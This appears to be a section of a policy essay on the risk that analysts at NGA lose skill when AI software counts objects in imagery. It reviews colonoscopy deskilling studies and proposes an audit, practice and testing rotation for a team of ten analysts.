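*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI software in late 2021. The centres then used the software on some days but not others. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795) before the software arrived, and in 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) on days without AI afterwards.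 The drop was 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Lost skill is only one possible explanation. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. The average number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Either the loss of skill outweighed the software's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

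*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several of these objections and calls the study a contested first signal. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

A later Norwegian trial found no loss in how often doctors detected a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

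| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3 per cent | 26.7 per cent | 27.2 per cent |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9 per cent | 39.5 per cent | 36.3 per cent |

The less experienced doctors improved with the software and did not fall below their starting point without it. But they were gaining practice throughout, which could hide a loss, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced group, the confidence interval allows a final rate of about 23 to 31 per cent, so a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

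The timing of the measurements may explain part of the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using the software. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline.

These studies make it plausible, but do not establish, that experts who use AI every day lose a modest amount of skill, possibly temporarily. The results carry over to NGA in one important respect, because they measure how often specialists find something without help, as an auditor must. Analysts lose more practice than endoscopists did, because endoscopists examined every patient themselves, with or without AI, while an analyst whose software releases a count never opens the image. But analysts will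 still study other images, and no endoscopy study has followed people who stopped looking at a whole class of cases.

The effect on beginners may matter more to NGA than the effect on veterans. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group did especially badly at finding errors in code. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a reading comprehension experiment with 168 people. Those who had used AI solved 76 per cent of the final problems after it was taken away, compared with 89 per cent for the rest. Neither task resembles searching an image, and both experiments were too short to show what happens over a career.

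### Whether routine counts are worth keeping

A manager could reasonably reply that after the first month, an analyst learns very little from counting the same twelve fighters every morning. If one routine image in 500 contains a decoy, an analyst who checks 50 a day will see one about every two working weeks, and may not be told when she gets it wrong. A trainer with access to NGA's archive could show her ten decoys in a morning and explain each one. Checking a model's boxes may teach her even less than counting from scratch, since she can just click "accept".

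There is some evidence that people can learn what normal looks like from a well-chosen set of examples. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* reports four experiments in which novices learned to recognise 14 kinds of ordinary items passengers may carry. They could then search simulated bags effectively, although their training had concentrated on harmless objects. An analyst could study sheds, fuel trucks and wrecks in the same way.

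AI can also help with the teaching. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial with 12 trainee radiologists learning to read breast ultrasound. The average score was 52 for those who learned with computer-aided diagnosis, 54 for those taught in person by an expert, and 38 for those who studied alone. With so few trainees, these results are only suggestive, but they give some support to Baker's hope that the AI agent he uses at work will one day help "to train me".

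Whether people learn from AI seems to depend on whether they still do the thinking themselves. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, points out that novices have the most to gain from AI's help and perhaps the most to lose, because it can replace the effort that builds expertise. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received feedback on how they were using an AI assistant later did about as well without it as people who had never had one, so the feedback prevented a loss of skill but didn't add any.

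The reply is right about much of the counting, since NGA does not need to keep analysts confirming thousands of easy detections just for practice. The reply is weaker on knowledge of particular places. An analyst can learn from a training set what a wreck looks like, but not that a particular wreck has been beside a runway for years. The time saved also helps only if managers protect it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now", so NGA would have to test any remedy it chose.

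### A rotation for a team of ten

Suppose ten analysts oversee a product line that releases 3,000 routine reports a week. Checking every report for ten minutes would take 500 hours, but the team works only 400. The schedule below uses 110 hours to maintain the analysts' skills and the quality of the reports.

| Work | Hours a week | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing 300 released reports | 50 | Each analyst reads 30 images |
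| Practice on archive images | 20 | Two hours each, with known answers |
| Correcting the model | 40 | One analyst spends the week with the engineers |
| Difficult cases and interpretation | 290 | Everyone else's remaining time |

The audit already gives analysts practice, because they read each image before seeing the report. NGA would need the audit anyway, so the practice takes no extra time. Junior analysts should do the same share of the audit as senior ones and then compare answers with a senior colleague on some of the images, which would take a little more time. They should also keep the same few sites for a year or more to learn what is normally there.

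A random audit contains few rare objects, so practice on archived images should include them. Trainers would mix images of decoys, snow, damaged vehicles and empty sites, using only images whose contents someone has verified from another source. Analysts would examine the images without the model's bounding boxes and get the answers the same day.

The analyst on model correction would sort the week's errors by cause, label new examples and check the model's next version on old images. With ten people taking turns, each would do this about five times a year. Rotating the job shows junior analysts how models fail, so that knowledge isn't limited to one or two veterans.

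NGA has to test people without AI to find out whether the rotation works. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, people scored higher with AI than they did later on their own. An analyst who performs well with the model's boxes on the screen may perform badly without them. NGA should also record scores before it drops per-item confirmation. The Polish researchers could look for a decline only because they had figures from before the software was introduced.

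Suppose that every three months each analyst takes a test with 60 hidden objects and normally finds 85 per cent of them. One analyst's score would have to fall by about 14 percentage points to stand out from chance. For the whole team, with 600 objects, a fall of about 4 points would be enough if the errors were independent. The test can therefore detect a gradual decline across the team much earlier than a similar decline in one analyst.

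Other signs might appear sooner. Junior analysts might stop improving after their first year, or auditors might start making the model's typical mistakes in their own first readings, such as misidentifying the same shed. Managers might also cancel practice whenever a crisis begins. Missing an occasional week would do little harm, but an agency that constantly deals with crises might never carry out the rotation it planned.

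A decline in skill also weakens the audit without making its results look worse, because auditors who miss more errors report fewer of them. When the team's score falls below the level NGA assumed when it approved the product, the agency should send some of the reports back to analysts for checking. This would protect readers and give analysts some of the practice they have been missing. The practice would help rusty veterans more quickly than juniors who never learned the skill, and NGA would also need enough experienced people left to teach the juniors.
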